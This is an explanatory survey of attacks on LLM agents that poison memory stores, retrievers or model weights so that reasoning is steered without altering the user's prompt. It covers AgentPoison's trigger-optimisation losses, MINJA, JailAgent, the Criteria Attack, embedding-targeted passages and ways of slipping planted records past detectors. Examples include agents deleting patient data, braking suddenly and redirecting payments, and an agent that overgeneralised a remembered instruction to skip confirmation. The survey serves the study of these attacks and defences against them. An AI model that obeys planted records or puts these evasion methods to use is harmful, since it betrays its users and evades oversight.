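# Attacks on LLM agents that steer reasoning and memory retrieval without changing the user's prompt

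## How an agent retrieves memories, reasons and acts

An LLM agent is software that lets a large language model (LLM) work on a task over several steps. The model plans, calls tools such as a database or a web browser, reads the results and continues until it has an answer. Many agents also keep records in a long-term memory that outlasts the session, and search it when a new request arrives. Developers have built such agents to query hospital records, shop online, answer questions about videos and plan a car's path.

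The user prompt (the request as the user typed it) is only one part of the text the model receives, and an attacker may be able to alter the other parts. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into a document, web page or tool result that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. This works because an LLM receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with no structural boundary between instructions and data. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists this weakness first among the vulnerabilities of agent memory. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a system produce what the attacker chose when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, and leaves its behavior normal otherwise. Attackers traditionally installed backdoors by tampering with a model's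 training data, but they can also install one through the store of records an agent retrieves from, without changing the model.

### One request, step by step

Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024) built *EHRAgent*, an agent that answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records. This task is difficult. One of their test databases, MIMIC-III, spreads the records of 46,000 patients over 26 tables, and clinicians normally have to ask a data engineer when they want something unusual from such a system.

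Suppose a clinician asks how many patients received aspirin last year. The model first reads descriptions of the tables and columns and writes a note on where the relevant data probably are, in this case the drug-name column of the prescriptions table. The retriever, the component that selects stored records for a request, then compares the question with past questions in long-term memory and returns the most similar ones, each with the code that solved it. Finally, the agent assembles the model's main input from the clinician's question and four parts the clinician did not write: the table descriptions, the definitions of the available tools, the retrieved examples and the note.

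The model uses this input to write a plan as Python code. A separate program runs the code and returns either a result or an error message. After an error, the agent asks an LLM for the most probable cause before trying again. Shi and colleagues call this step "rubber duck" debugging, after programmers' habit of explaining a bug aloud to a rubber duck. The agent repeats this cycle until the model outputs a stop word or the agent reaches its step limit, and the clinician then gets the answer. If the case went well, the agent stores the question and its code in long-term memory as an example for similar questions.

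Everything that accumulates during the cycle (reasoning, code, error messages) forms the agent's short-term memory and disappears when the session ends. Only what the agent writes to the store survives, and agents differ in what they save. EHRAgent keeps successful cases. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which the user's feedback determines whether the agent keeps an episode. Both rules select episodes by whether they worked, without checking where the text in them came from.

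### Finding the most similar records

The original EHRAgent measures similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one question into another. This measure is crude because it rates questions with the same meaning but different wording as dissimilar. Agents more often use embeddings. An embedding is a vector, typically of several hundred numbers, that an encoder computes from a text so that similar texts have vectors close together. For their work on AgentPoison, an attack on agent memory, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) ran EHRAgent with embedding retrievers. They also enlarged its memory from four records to 700 because nearly all the attacks they compared worked well against such a small memory.

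The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposite. Vectors of length 1 (unit vectors) make the denominator 1, so the dot product alone gives the answer. Top-k retrieval computes this number for every record in the store and returns the k records with the highest values.

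In a two-dimensional example, the current aspirin question is a unit vector at 25 degrees, and the memory holds three past questions: one about blood pressure at 0 degrees, one about aspirin in an earlier year at 20 degrees, and one about ibuprofen at 40 degrees. Their angles from the current question are 25, 5 and 15 degrees, and the cosines are 0.906, 0.996 and 0.966. With k = 2, the retriever returns the earlier aspirin question and the ibuprofen question, so the model does not receive the one about blood pressure.

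The ranking is relative, so top-k retrieval returns k records however poor the match. A request at 120 degrees, far from anything in the store, would bring back the same two records, now with cosines of −0.17 and 0.17. Chen and colleagues describe memory as a set of keys and values, where each key is a past request and its value is the solution. The retriever compares the new request only with the keys, then returns the value stored with each key it selects. This leaves retrieval open to attack, because the ranking doesn't depend on whether a solution is right or who wrote it.

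Some agents combine embedding search with another method. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes an agent that searches once with embeddings and once with BM25, a standard keyword-matching score, and passes on every record that either search returns, so a record needs to do well in only one of them. *A Language Agent for Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2023) presents Agent-Driver, a driving system that uses embeddings to shortlist past driving scenes and then has an LLM pick the closest one.

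An agent may search its memory with something other than the user's sentence. Agent-Driver uses a description of the current traffic scene. RAP, an agent by Kagaya, Thong and colleagues (2024), scores each stored episode by a weighted average of how similar its task, overall plan and recorded steps are to the current task, plan and step. When the model writes in the middle of a task that it needs to find the watch, RAP turns this into the search phrase "search watch" and searches memory again. The retrieved episodes therefore depend on the model's own reasoning as well as the user's request, and the model uses them in its next piece of reasoning.

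### Why retrieved records carry weight

The model receives the retrieved records as worked examples. Dong and colleagues represent the input as a series of pairs, each a past request and the reasoning that followed it, and then the new request without its reasoning. Language models are good at continuing patterns, so the model tends to supply reasoning of the same kind. Researchers call this in-context learning, where examples in the input change what the model does without changing the model itself. EHRAgent's memory exists to provide such examples. If the retrieved code looked up a drug in a certain table and counted patients in a certain way, the new code will probably do the same.

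Kagaya and colleagues measured how much such examples can help. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, GPT-3.5 succeeded in 52.2% of 134 test games without stored episodes and in 85.8% with RAP. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, its success rate over 100 shopping instructions rose from 35% to 48%. RAP also writes an overall plan before it starts, so these gains cannot be attributed to memory alone. Comparing RAP with and without added successes from 1,000 training tasks comes closer to isolating the effect of memory. The added successes raised the ALFWorld success rate from 85.8% to 91.0%, a smaller gain of about seven games.

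Those models are several generations old, but remembered text still influences newer agents. *The Memory Trap* (2026) compares agents in fresh sessions with and without memory of earlier, innocent interactions. In one case, a user tells the agent during a routine clean-up to go ahead without checking. The agent makes a note not to ask for confirmation, and in a later simulated task it sends a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Agents also overgeneralised when their memory held the raw transcript of what the user had typed, so careless note-taking is only part of the problem. No attacker was involved, but an attacker who could write to the memory could exploit the same tendency to apply a remembered instruction far outside the situation it came from.

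### Kinds of memory

"Long-term memory" covers stores that serve different purposes. Dash and colleagues call records of past actions and their outcomes, such as EHRAgent's solved questions, "experience memory". These are the records whose methods the model copies.

Factual memory holds statements about the user or the environment. A hospital assistant might store that a doctor works in cardiology and wants results by ward. The model uses these statements as premises rather than as methods to copy, and a false premise can make the answer wrong even if every later step is sound.

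An external knowledge base is reference material that someone other than the agent usually compiles, such as a hospital's drug guide. One of the agents that Chen and colleagues tested searches 10,000 passages from Wikipedia. Agent-Driver has both kinds of store: a "commonsense memory" of traffic rules, which users can write themselves, and an "experience memory" of past scenes and the driving decision that followed each. The retrieval step can be identical for a knowledge base and a memory of episodes, so researchers often attack both with the same method, although in practice the two differ in who can add a record.

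Some recent agents also have procedural memory, which contains sets of instructions that the agent loads and follows when they seem to match a task. Dash and colleagues think a bad entry does the most harm in this store, because its contents directly govern what the agent does.

When memory is shared between users, an agent can retrieve an episode from one person's session as a worked example in another's. Dong and colleagues assume a single store for all users, which they describe as common because an agent needs many past cases to draw on. *MemoryGraft* gives the example of MetaGPT agents, which save successful episodes under shared paths so that later runs can reuse them.

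### The agents on which researchers test attacks

The same few research agents appear throughout the experiments. They are prototypes, and most are older than the models researchers now run in them.

ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a pattern in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as a search, reading the result of each action before it reasons further. Attack studies mostly use it for question answering, often on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions (such as whether Aristotle used a laptop) that don't state the intermediate steps needed to answer them. In *Stop Fixating on Prompts*, which introduced the JailAgent attack, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a ReAct variant called ReAct-UALA on StrategyQA, HotpotQA and MMLU. Each HotpotQA answer draws on several Wikipedia articles, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across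 academic and professional subjects.

EHRAgent appears in most of the major studies, usually with MIMIC-III or eICU, another database of patient records. It makes many mistakes even without an attack. In the JailAgent experiments, it solved only 56.55% of the MIMIC-III questions when it ran on GPT-5 and was not attacked. Any count of wrong answers under attack has to be compared with that baseline.

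RAP is essentially a ReAct agent with a memory of successful episodes. Attack studies run it on WebShop, where it searches and clicks through a catalogue of 1.18 million real Amazon products to find the one that fits an instruction. For WebShop, RAP retrieves three episodes and shows the model only the most similar action from each, with the five actions on either side.

Agent-Driver turns the output of a car's perception software into text. The LLM calls functions from a library of more than 20, for example to get the position of the vehicle ahead, and then retrieves traffic rules and the most similar past scene. It reasons about which objects matter, chooses a manoeuvre, and writes a trajectory as a list of coordinates. The system then checks the trajectory for collisions. The version that Chen and colleagues attacked had 23,000 experiences in memory. Agent-Driver has almost no user prompt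 in the ordinary sense, because it responds to the state of the road.

Two unrelated systems from March 2024 share the name *VideoAgent*. The JailAgent experiments use the one by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), which answers questions about long videos. It looks at a few evenly spaced frames, judges whether they are enough, and uses image-recognition tools to fetch more if they are not. It used about eight frames per video on average and answered 54.1% of questions correctly on EgoSchema, a test using long first-person videos. Wang and colleagues designed it to retrieve frames from the video in question, not material from past sessions. The other system, by Fan, Ma and colleagues (2024), first converts the video into a memory, with a caption for every two-second segment and a database of the people and objects that appear. The model then uses tools to query that memory.

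## What it means to leave the user prompt unchanged

Mao and colleagues say that their attack, JailAgent, does not modify the user's prompt "in any form". Other researchers make similar claims about quite different attacks, so an exact definition helps. An attack leaves the user prompt unchanged if the text a legitimate user submits is the same, character for character, with or without the attack.

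The test concerns only one ingredient of the model's input. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, write that input as

C = A(I, H, p, q),

where q is the current request, I the developer's instructions, H the history of the session so far, and p whatever the agent has loaded from storage. A is the procedure that puts them together. An attack passes the test if q stays fixed, whatever happens to I, H and p. Something else has to change, either in the input or in the model itself, or the attack would have no effect.

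Their experiments nearly apply this test directly. They gave an agent the attacker's text in one session, then ended the session and discarded the conversation. Next, they sent a clean request in a new session, where only the agent's memory, files and other stored data remained.

### Four hard cases

AgentPoison requires a change to the user's prompt. Its attacker plants records that contain a trigger, and the agent retrieves them when the same trigger appears in a request. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, the agent receives q ⊕ x_t, the user's query with the trigger inserted at some position, instead of q. The attack is designed not to affect unaltered prompts, which should still get their normal answers.

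Someone therefore has to get the trigger into the victim's request. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) mentions an exploit that could do something similar. A website adds text to whatever a visitor copies from it, and the visitor pastes the result into ChatGPT. The visitor submits the added text, but it would not be there without the attack, so the prompt has changed.

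MINJA meets the test of leaving the user prompt unchanged if the test applies to the victim's prompt. Dong and colleagues assume that the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent with shared memory and cannot change anyone else's queries. The attacker's own queries carry extra text that leads the agent to store misleading records. When another user later asks about a particular patient in their own words, the patient's ID helps retrieve those records. Almost every attack alters someone's input at some point, so the test has to apply to the request that goes wrong.

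JailAgent is harder to judge. It uses the words in a query that most influence the output as its trigger, so it doesn't need to insert one. It also makes copies of the query with key words swapped for synonyms, but these serve as the keys of planted records. The user's own text stays the same, so JailAgent does leave the prompt unchanged. However, the attacker has to see the request, or one very like it, whereas MINJA's attacker only needs to know a term that the victim will use. JailAgent also has an attacker-trained model choose the final answer from several candidates. This seems to require more than the memory-store access that Mao and colleagues grant the attacker in their threat model.

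The last case is the Criteria Attack from *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026). A model receives a trusted instruction, such as to decide whether an email is spam, together with an email from outside. The attacker appends false criteria for spam to the email, which changes the model's input but not the instruction. If the application fetches the email itself, the attack leaves the user prompt unchanged. If the user pastes the email into a chat window under a question, the attacker's text becomes part of the user prompt, so the attack no longer qualifies. Classifying the same attack in two ways is a little awkward, but the difference is real because a filter that reads only the user's message could catch the attack only in the second situation.

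### Who supplies the trigger, and what the attacker can reach

A trigger can be a word that users already type. In *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) built backdoors into the model behind an agent by fine-tuning it on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. In one version, the trigger is the word "sneakers", and the agent looks only at Adidas products when a shopper asks for sneakers. Because shoppers type that word themselves, the attack leaves the user prompt unchanged even though the prompt contains the trigger.

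In another version, the trigger is something in the environment. The agent behaves normally until Adidas products appear in its search results, then picks one without considering whether another product would be better. Yang and colleagues also trained an agent with no inserted trigger. It always uses one particular translation tool, and its translations are still correct.

They argue that everyday triggers make a backdoor more dangerous because anyone shopping for shoes can set this one off, whereas typically only the attacker knows a traditional backdoor's trigger. In *Rethinking Reasoning*, a survey of backdoors that exploit a model's reasoning, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that most methods still relied on explicit triggers, which input filters and human readers can spot. They suggest that researchers instead work on attacks triggered by the meaning of a situation.

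Text planted through documents can have a trigger too. Dash and colleagues describe a planted command that takes effect only when the user gives a common affirmative reply. *MemPoison* (2026) includes records that look neutral in routine use and cause harm only when a particular situation arises naturally. A record needs no trigger if it ends up in a memory block that the agent always loads. In an example from *MemoryDojo* (2026), an instruction from an email entered such a block during the first session in Letta, a framework for agents with memory. The block was still part of the agent's input before session 20.

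Researchers disagree about how much access an attacker can realistically have. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls earlier attacks impractical because they need access to either the memory store or the agent, and access to the agent would require the user's credentials. The objection about credentials is weak against MINJA, because an attacker can use any account if users share a memory. Chen and colleagues defend assuming that the attacker has write access by pointing to agents that rely on an outside retrieval service or on sources that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. If an agent has a private memory and doesn't rely on such services or sources, documents and tool results seem the most plausible route for an attack.

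The table sorts the attacks by who supplies the trigger (rows) and what the attacker can reach (columns).

| Trigger comes from | Memory store | Shared agent | Documents and tool results | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, who inserts it into the request | AgentPoison | — | — | Traditional backdoor with an inserted phrase |
| User's ordinary wording | JailAgent | MINJA | Command that waits for the user to agree | "Sneakers" backdoor |
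| Environment | — | — | Dormant record that a later situation activates | "Adidas" backdoor |
| Nobody | — | — | Criteria Attack; instruction in always-loaded memory | Translation-tool backdoor |

Only the attacks in the top row fail the test. A dash means that none of these examples fits, though such an attack may still be possible. Agent-Driver responds to the traffic scene instead of a user's words, so any trigger would belong to the environment.

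### Different meanings of "reasoning hijacking"

Mao and colleagues use "reasoning hijacking" for the middle stage of JailAgent, in which they train the model that ranks candidate answers. Their broader aim is to steer an agent's reasoning through the records it retrieves. Liu and colleagues use the same phrase for planting false decision criteria. "Chain-of-thought hijacking" refers to forging a model's reasoning and putting it back into the request so that the model stops refusing dangerous questions. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) covers this technique, which normally edits the prompt.

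Steering agents and planting criteria both differ from goal hijacking, where the model drops the user's task for the attacker's. In goal hijacking, an assistant asked to summarise emails might send phishing messages instead. When an attacker hijacks its reasoning, the assistant still does the task the user requested, such as sorting spam, but applies a false definition of spam.

Hu and colleagues' survey distinguishes passive attacks, in which the model follows a planted malicious rule, from active attacks, in which it picks up a flawed pattern from planted examples and applies it to new cases. False criteria work mostly as passive attacks and retrieved records as active ones, although the Criteria Attack also includes made-up reasoning for the model to imitate.

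The two groups also define a successful attack differently, so their success rates measure different things. Mao and colleagues describe their target as an agent that takes unintended actions but still reaches the correct final result. Liu and colleagues set three conditions: the task instruction stays the same, no injected text directly orders a label or a change of task, and the final label differs from the one the model would have given without the attack. If an agent reasoned badly but still answered correctly, Mao and colleagues could count the attack as a success, while Liu and colleagues would count it as a failure.

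The condition about not ordering a label is also weaker than it sounds. The Criteria Attack injects text that applies the false criteria to the email and gives the wrong label as the conclusion, so the model is handed the answer without being ordered to give it.

### Is this just indirect prompt injection?

There is a good case that these attacks are indirect prompt injection under another name. When Greshake and colleagues introduced that term in 2023, they warned that an attack could persist across sessions by copying the injected text into memory. *SEAL* (2026) lists retrieved memories, along with tool descriptions, among the places where an indirect injection can hide. Persistence within a single task is not new either. *AgentSys* (2026) points out that an injected instruction has more chances to get past defences the longer the workflow runs. Liu and colleagues themselves present the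 Criteria Attack as a form of indirect prompt injection.

The label does not cover everything in the table, though. MINJA is a direct injection because its attacker types into the agent's normal input box, but this happens in an earlier session than the one the attack affects. A backdoor in the model's weights needs no injected instruction when the victim uses the agent.

Xie and colleagues seem to offer the best way to settle this, by treating the terms as descriptions of different aspects of an attack. "Indirect" describes how the attacker's text arrives, while "memory poisoning" describes what it corrupts. They also distinguish attacks that end with the session from attacks that carry over into a later one, and both direct and indirect injections can carry over. One attack can therefore have several labels. For example, *Hidden in Memory* (2026) examines an attack that uses indirect injection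 to poison the agent's memory. Its immediate effect is to write an entry to memory, which can influence the agent's use of files, code or tools in later sessions.

Persistence makes the attacker's job easier in one respect. Dash and colleagues point out that memory poisoning needs only one successful write, whereas the text of an ordinary injection must be in the model's context each time for the attack to work.

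The delay between the memory write and the harm also helps the attacker. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an imported note contains an instruction to name a company called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries, and the agent saves this as a default rule. In a later session, the user asks for a routine summary, and the agent lists Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel. The attacker did not need to be present or to know when the request would come, and anyone who inspected the request would find nothing wrong with it.

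Delay also lets the attacker divide harmful content among several records, each plausible by itself, as some attacks in *MemPoison* do. Agents often summarise what they save, so the stored text may not look much like the original. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore counts a write as successful if information that serves the attacker's objective survives, whatever the wording.

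When an agent retrieves memory selectively, a planted record can go unused until a relevant request triggers its retrieval. This lets the attacker target particular users or topics, but the agent may also never retrieve the record. Xie and colleagues found that stored text always reached the model when the agent loaded it automatically, but only about half the time when the agent had to search for it. In 79.4% of the cases where stored text did not reach the model, the agent had not run a search.

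Of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, HERMES copies its memory into the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) at the start of each session, while OpenClaw has to call a search tool. Planted entries influenced HERMES's later behaviour far more often, and this difference in design probably explains much of the gap. A poisoned memory can also reach an agent without appearing in the main search results. *MemoryDojo* gives an example from a memory system called Memora, in which a poisoned episode reached the agent through a link from a harmless fact.

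Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on memory poisoning, which gives a rough idea of how far the two categories overlap. The best detector caught attacks with recognisable patterns, such as explicit commands, at about twice the rate it caught attacks that read like legitimate content. In one example of the second kind, a network guide describes re-entering a password at a web address as standard procedure. The address belongs to the attacker, but the sentence contains no command, and the agent stores it as a fact about the network.

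## How a planted record gets retrieved

In a large store, a planted record must rank above almost all of the thousands of honest records to be among the few that the retriever adds to the model's input. The attacker usually can't change how the retriever ranks records, but can choose the planted record's text, which determines its embedding. In some attacks, the attacker can also shift the embedding of the request. AgentPoison does both. Chen and colleagues describe it as the first backdoor attack on LLM agents through their memory or knowledge base, and later attacks reuse much of its method.

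### AgentPoison

The attacker can add a few records to the store and has full access to the encoder that computes the embeddings. Each planted record's key is an ordinary request with the trigger inserted, and its value is a solution that leads to the action the attacker wants.

A planted record's value can look correct to anyone who checks it. For Agent-Driver, Chen and colleagues took real driving scenes in which the recorded decision was already to stop, and added only the trigger to the description. These examples lead the model to associate the trigger with stopping. For the other two agents in the study, they altered the solutions in the records.

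The trigger is only a few words long, yet it has to bring very different requests to the same place in the embedding space. Chen and colleagues express this aim as two losses, quantities that the attacker's search tries to make as small as possible. The uniqueness loss is

L_uni(x_t) = −(1 / (N·|Q|)) Σ_n Σ_j ‖E(q_j ⊕ x_t) − c_n‖.

Here E is the encoder, Q is a sample of ordinary requests q_j, and q_j ⊕ x_t is a request with the trigger x_t inserted. The points c_1 to c_N are the cluster centres of the ordinary records' keys. The loss is the negative average distance between triggered requests and these centres, so a smaller loss means a greater distance.

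The compactness loss is

L_cpt(x_t) = (1 / |Q|) Σ_j ‖E(q_j ⊕ x_t) − Ē(x_t)‖,

where Ē(x_t) is the mean embedding of the triggered requests. It is small when they lie close together. The attacker minimises L_uni + λ·L_cpt, with λ setting the weight of the second term. Uniqueness alone could scatter the triggered requests in different directions, and compactness alone could gather them in the middle of the ordinary ones.

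Two constraints limit the choice of trigger. The first concerns the target action a_m:

L_tar(x_t) = −(1 / |Q|) Σ_j p(a_m | q_j ⊕ x_t, retrieved records) ≤ η_tar.

In words, the model must be likely enough to take the target action once it has the triggered request and the planted records. If the attacker can't read the model's probabilities, counting how often it takes the action in repeated trials gives an estimate. The second constraint is on coherence:

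L_coh(x_t) = −(1 / T) Σ_i log p(token i | earlier tokens) ≤ η_coh.

This measures how unlikely the T tokens in the triggered request are, on average, under a small language model (GPT-2 in the experiments). A low value means the request reads like ordinary text, which makes the trigger harder to spot.

The attacker searches for the trigger by replacing tokens, because words can't be changed gradually. The search starts from several phrases that an LLM suggests as relevant to the agent's task. In each round, the attacker uses the gradient of the two losses to estimate which replacements would help most, favours those that keep the text coherent, and drops those that make the target action too unlikely. The best few candidates go into the next round. Almost no candidate meets the target constraint at first, so the attacker also accepts any that improves on the previous round.

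### The geometry of an inserted trigger

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the clinician's aspirin question was at 25 degrees, and memory held honest records at 0 degrees (blood pressure), 20 degrees (aspirin in an earlier year) and 40 degrees (ibuprofen). Suppose the attacker plants two records at 88 and 92 degrees and finds a trigger that moves the question to 90 degrees. The question's cosine similarity is then 0.999 with each planted record, 0.643 with the ibuprofen record and 0.342 with the earlier aspirin record. With k = 2, the retriever returns only the planted records.

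Without the trigger, the question stays at 25 degrees, and the planted records have cosines of 0.454 and 0.391, well below those of all three honest records. The planted records would be the nearest for any request from 64 degrees to far beyond 90, but ordinary requests never fall there. This is why the attacker wants triggered requests to be far from ordinary ones and close to each other.

### What the experiments found

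Chen and colleagues attacked Agent-Driver, EHRAgent, and a ReAct agent that answers StrategyQA questions. They tested each agent with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 and with two kinds of retriever, for twelve combinations in total. The attacks aimed to make Agent-Driver stop suddenly, EHRAgent delete a patient's data, and the ReAct agent give a wrong or unhelpful answer.

AgentPoison compares its attack with four other methods. GCG and AutoDAN come from research on making chatbots break their rules. The Corpus Poisoning Attack (CPA) optimises passages so that a search system returns them for many queries, while BadChain plants examples of faulty reasoning without optimising the trigger for retrieval.

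The table shows AgentPoison's results, averaged over the four combinations for each agent. Retrieval counts as successful only if every record the agent retrieves was planted.

| Agent | Records in store | Planted records | Trigger length | Retrieval success | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | 23,000 | 20 | 6 tokens | 81.2% | 57.5% |
| ReAct on StrategyQA | 10,000 | 4 | 5 tokens | 63.8% | 68.5% |
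| EHRAgent | 700 | 2 | 2 tokens | 98.4% | 61.6% |

Over all twelve combinations, retrieval succeeded in 81.2% of tests and the attack had its final harmful effect in 62.6%, although what counts as that effect differs by agent. Chen and colleagues report that planted records make up less than 0.1% of the store. This is true for the first two agents, but the third has two planted records among 700, or nearly 0.3%.

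Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by 0.74 percentage points on average. The published accuracies produce this figure if every combination in which accuracy rose counts as no change. The largest fall was 4 points, for the question-answering agent with Llama 3. Still, AgentPoison reduced accuracy on these requests much less than CPA did. On Agent-Driver, accuracy fell by between 3.7 and 5.2 points with CPA, and by no more than 0.7 with AgentPoison.

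The attack needs few resources once the attacker has a good trigger. Planting a single record gave an average retrieval success rate of 62.0%, and a one-token trigger with 32 planted records gave 79.0%.

Chen and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn, using GPT-3.5 and one kind of retriever. Without the uniqueness loss, retrieval success fell from 80.0% to 57.4% on Agent-Driver and from 65.5% to 25.5% on StrategyQA. Removing the compactness loss also lowered retrieval success, but by less. Removing the coherence constraint, which makes the trigger look more natural, slightly raised retrieval success on both agents.

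An attacker may not need full access to the victim's own encoder, which would be a strong assumption. Triggers that Chen and colleagues optimised on one encoder generally worked on others, including a closed model from OpenAI, and transferred best between encoders with similar training. The researchers suggest this is because a region with an unusual meaning for one encoder is probably unusual for another. On two of the three agents, the attack also kept most of its effect against defences that filter or rephrase the request.

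### When nobody edits the request

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) measured how much AgentPoison depends on its trigger. The memory held 1,000 synthetic entries, such as reminders and user preferences, and the retriever returned five for each request. At least one planted record appeared for every request that contained the trigger, but for only 25% of the requests without it. An attacker who cannot edit the request therefore needs to write a planted record that the retriever will match to requests users already make.

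In the example, the attacker could plant a record at 27 degrees. Its cosine with the aspirin question at 25 degrees is 0.999, just above the honest aspirin record's 0.996, so it ranks first without a trigger. But it also ranks first for every request between 23.5 and 33.5 degrees, and second for many more. A question about ibuprofen doses at 35 degrees is 5 degrees from the honest ibuprofen record and 8 degrees from the planted one, so with k = 2 the model receives both.

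The planted record ranks first over a 10-degree range wherever it sits between its neighbours at 20 and 40 degrees, because each boundary of the range lies halfway to a neighbour. Adding honest records nearby would narrow the range.

Gowda measured a similar effect. As the memory grew to 1,000 entries, retrieval of planted records fell by a factor of 4.6 to 14% for a version of MINJA, and by a factor of 7.1 to 7% for a version of InjecMEM, both without triggers. The retrieval rate for AgentPoison with its trigger was unaffected. The memory's contents also matter, because MINJA's rate rose to 58% when Gowda filled part of the memory with passages from Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset.

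How far a planted text can reach also depends on what the attacker knows about the requests. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, studied this with search systems, where the attacker adds passages to a collection and users type their own queries. Their method, GASLITE, keeps the attacker's message fixed and appends text that it optimises to maximise

((1 / |Q|) Σ_q E(q)) · E(p),

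where p is the whole passage and Q a sample of the queries the attacker expects. In other words, it places the passage at the average position of those queries. With several passages to plant, it divides the queries into clusters and aims one passage at each. AgentPoison's search changes what will appear in the request, but GASLITE leaves the queries alone and changes only the passage.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine encoders on a collection of 8.8 million passages. When the attacker knew the exact query, a single planted passage always ranked first. When the attacker knew only the subject, such as Harry Potter, planting ten passages got at least one into the top ten for more than half of new queries on that subject with six of the nine encoders. When queries covered all kinds of subjects, even 100 planted passages reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of them with most encoders.

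These passages can also work in collections other than the one the attacker made them for. Ben-Tov and Sharif inserted ten of their Harry Potter passages into the text of the seven novels and loaded the combined text into OpenWebUI, a chat application that retrieves from the user's documents. A planted passage was among the top three results for 65% of 20 new questions. When the same message was planted without the optimised text, the rate was 5%.

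Some encoders are much easier to attack than others. In some, embeddings occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions, a property called anisotropy, so even random pairs of texts have high cosine similarity. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that such encoders tended to be more vulnerable. A likely reason is that when embeddings are crowded together, one passage can be close to many queries.

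### Reach against concealment

An attacker wants the agent to retrieve the planted record for the victim's request, however the victim words it, and not for other requests. These aims hardly conflict when the attacker can insert a trigger, because the trigger distinguishes the targeted requests from all others. Without a trigger, a record that matches many wordings of the targeted request will also match similar requests that the attacker isn't targeting.

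MINJA lowered agents' accuracy on ordinary questions in tests by Hongtao Wang, Se Yang and colleagues (2026), who compared it with their own attack, *MemPoison*. Their attack is separate from the *MemPoison* benchmark, a set of 1,227 test cases by Jifeng Gao and colleagues that is the source of the dormant and divided records described earlier. The tests ran MINJA against three agents whose memories stored text exactly as received. The personal assistant's accuracy fell from 93% to 46%, the financial agent's from 87% to 44%, and the medical agent's from 93% to 82%. AgentPoison lowered these agents' accuracy by at most three percentage points.

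They attribute MINJA's losses to planted records that are too close to legitimate ones, so ordinary questions retrieve them too. An assistant that suddenly gets half its answers wrong is likely to be noticed. However, the original version of MINJA ties the records to one victim with a distinctive term, such as a patient's ID, and these agents' questions may contain fewer such terms. The overlap could therefore be smaller in the setting Dong and colleagues designed MINJA for.

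A record that appears for many unrelated requests, called a hub, also stands out statistically. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) reports that a normal document appears in the results for 2% to 5% of queries, compared with 20% to 50% or more for a hub that an attacker has built. The paper's scanner runs many sample queries and counts how often each item comes up. It found 90% of the planted hubs while flagging only 0.2% of all items. Hubs that covered a single topic escaped the general scan, but a separate scan of each topic found them all.

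Gowda gives the conflict a mathematical form. Consider a detector that scores each new record c by its highest similarity to any request q in a history H of recent requests:

s(c) = max_{q∈H} cos(E(c), E(q)).

If the targeted request resembles those in the history, the suspicion score is nearly the same as the retrieval score, which the retriever uses to rank records. Gowda proves that when the two are equal, any small shift of the embedding that lowers the suspicion score also lowers the record's retrieval score. In the example, moving the planted record from 27 to 33 degrees reduces its similarity to the aspirin question only from 0.999 to 0.990, but that is enough to rank it behind the legitimate aspirin record.

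The proof covers smooth movements of an embedding, but an attacker edits words. Replacing about four or five words with synonyms let 80% to 100% of the planted records escape Gowda's detector without reducing retrieval. The replacements changed similarity by only 0.01 or 0.02, so many of these records must have already been near or below the threshold. Even without replacements, a detector of this type caught only 40% of the MINJA records and 20% of the InjecMEM records. A useful threshold is difficult to set because honest records about aspirin, like planted ones, are close to questions about aspirin.

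By contrast, the detector caught none of AgentPoison's records when Gowda calibrated it on ordinary requests, but all of them when the calibration included triggered requests. A detector calibrated only on requests near 25 degrees does not flag records at 90 degrees.

A low retrieval rate matters less in memory than in a single search, because the planted record stays in memory and later requests can retrieve it. If each request had an independent 14% chance of retrieving the record, the chance of at least one retrieval would pass 90% after 16 requests. An attacker who needs only one success can accept a low rate per request and stay better hidden.

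Some attackers look for a better compromise without editing the user's words. In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add cues for a whole topic to the planted record. They report that related requests retrieve it reliably, while requests on other topics are unaffected. Gowda's 7% for the same attack comes from a version with 15 records built from general templates, so the results may differ because the records matched the requests to different degrees. JailAgent uses losses from the same family as AgentPoison's but takes its trigger from words already in the user's query.

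An attacker can also put the trigger in something else the agent uses for its search. *MemVenom* (2026) does this with web agents that search memory using what they observe on a page. A few planted entries are retrieved often when the observation contains the trigger and rarely when it doesn't. Entries planted by an adapted version of CPA were also retrieved on clean observations. Putting the trigger in the observation helps conceal the planted entries without changing the user's prompt, but the attacker has to control something the agent will see at the right moment.

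### Memory systems that rewrite what they store

So far, the planted record has kept the attacker's wording, but many newer memory systems don't store text verbatim. A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0 use an LLM to pick out what seems worth remembering from a conversation, rephrase it and save it as short notes or facts. Developers do this to keep memory small and useful, but it also interferes with attacks that depend on exact wording.

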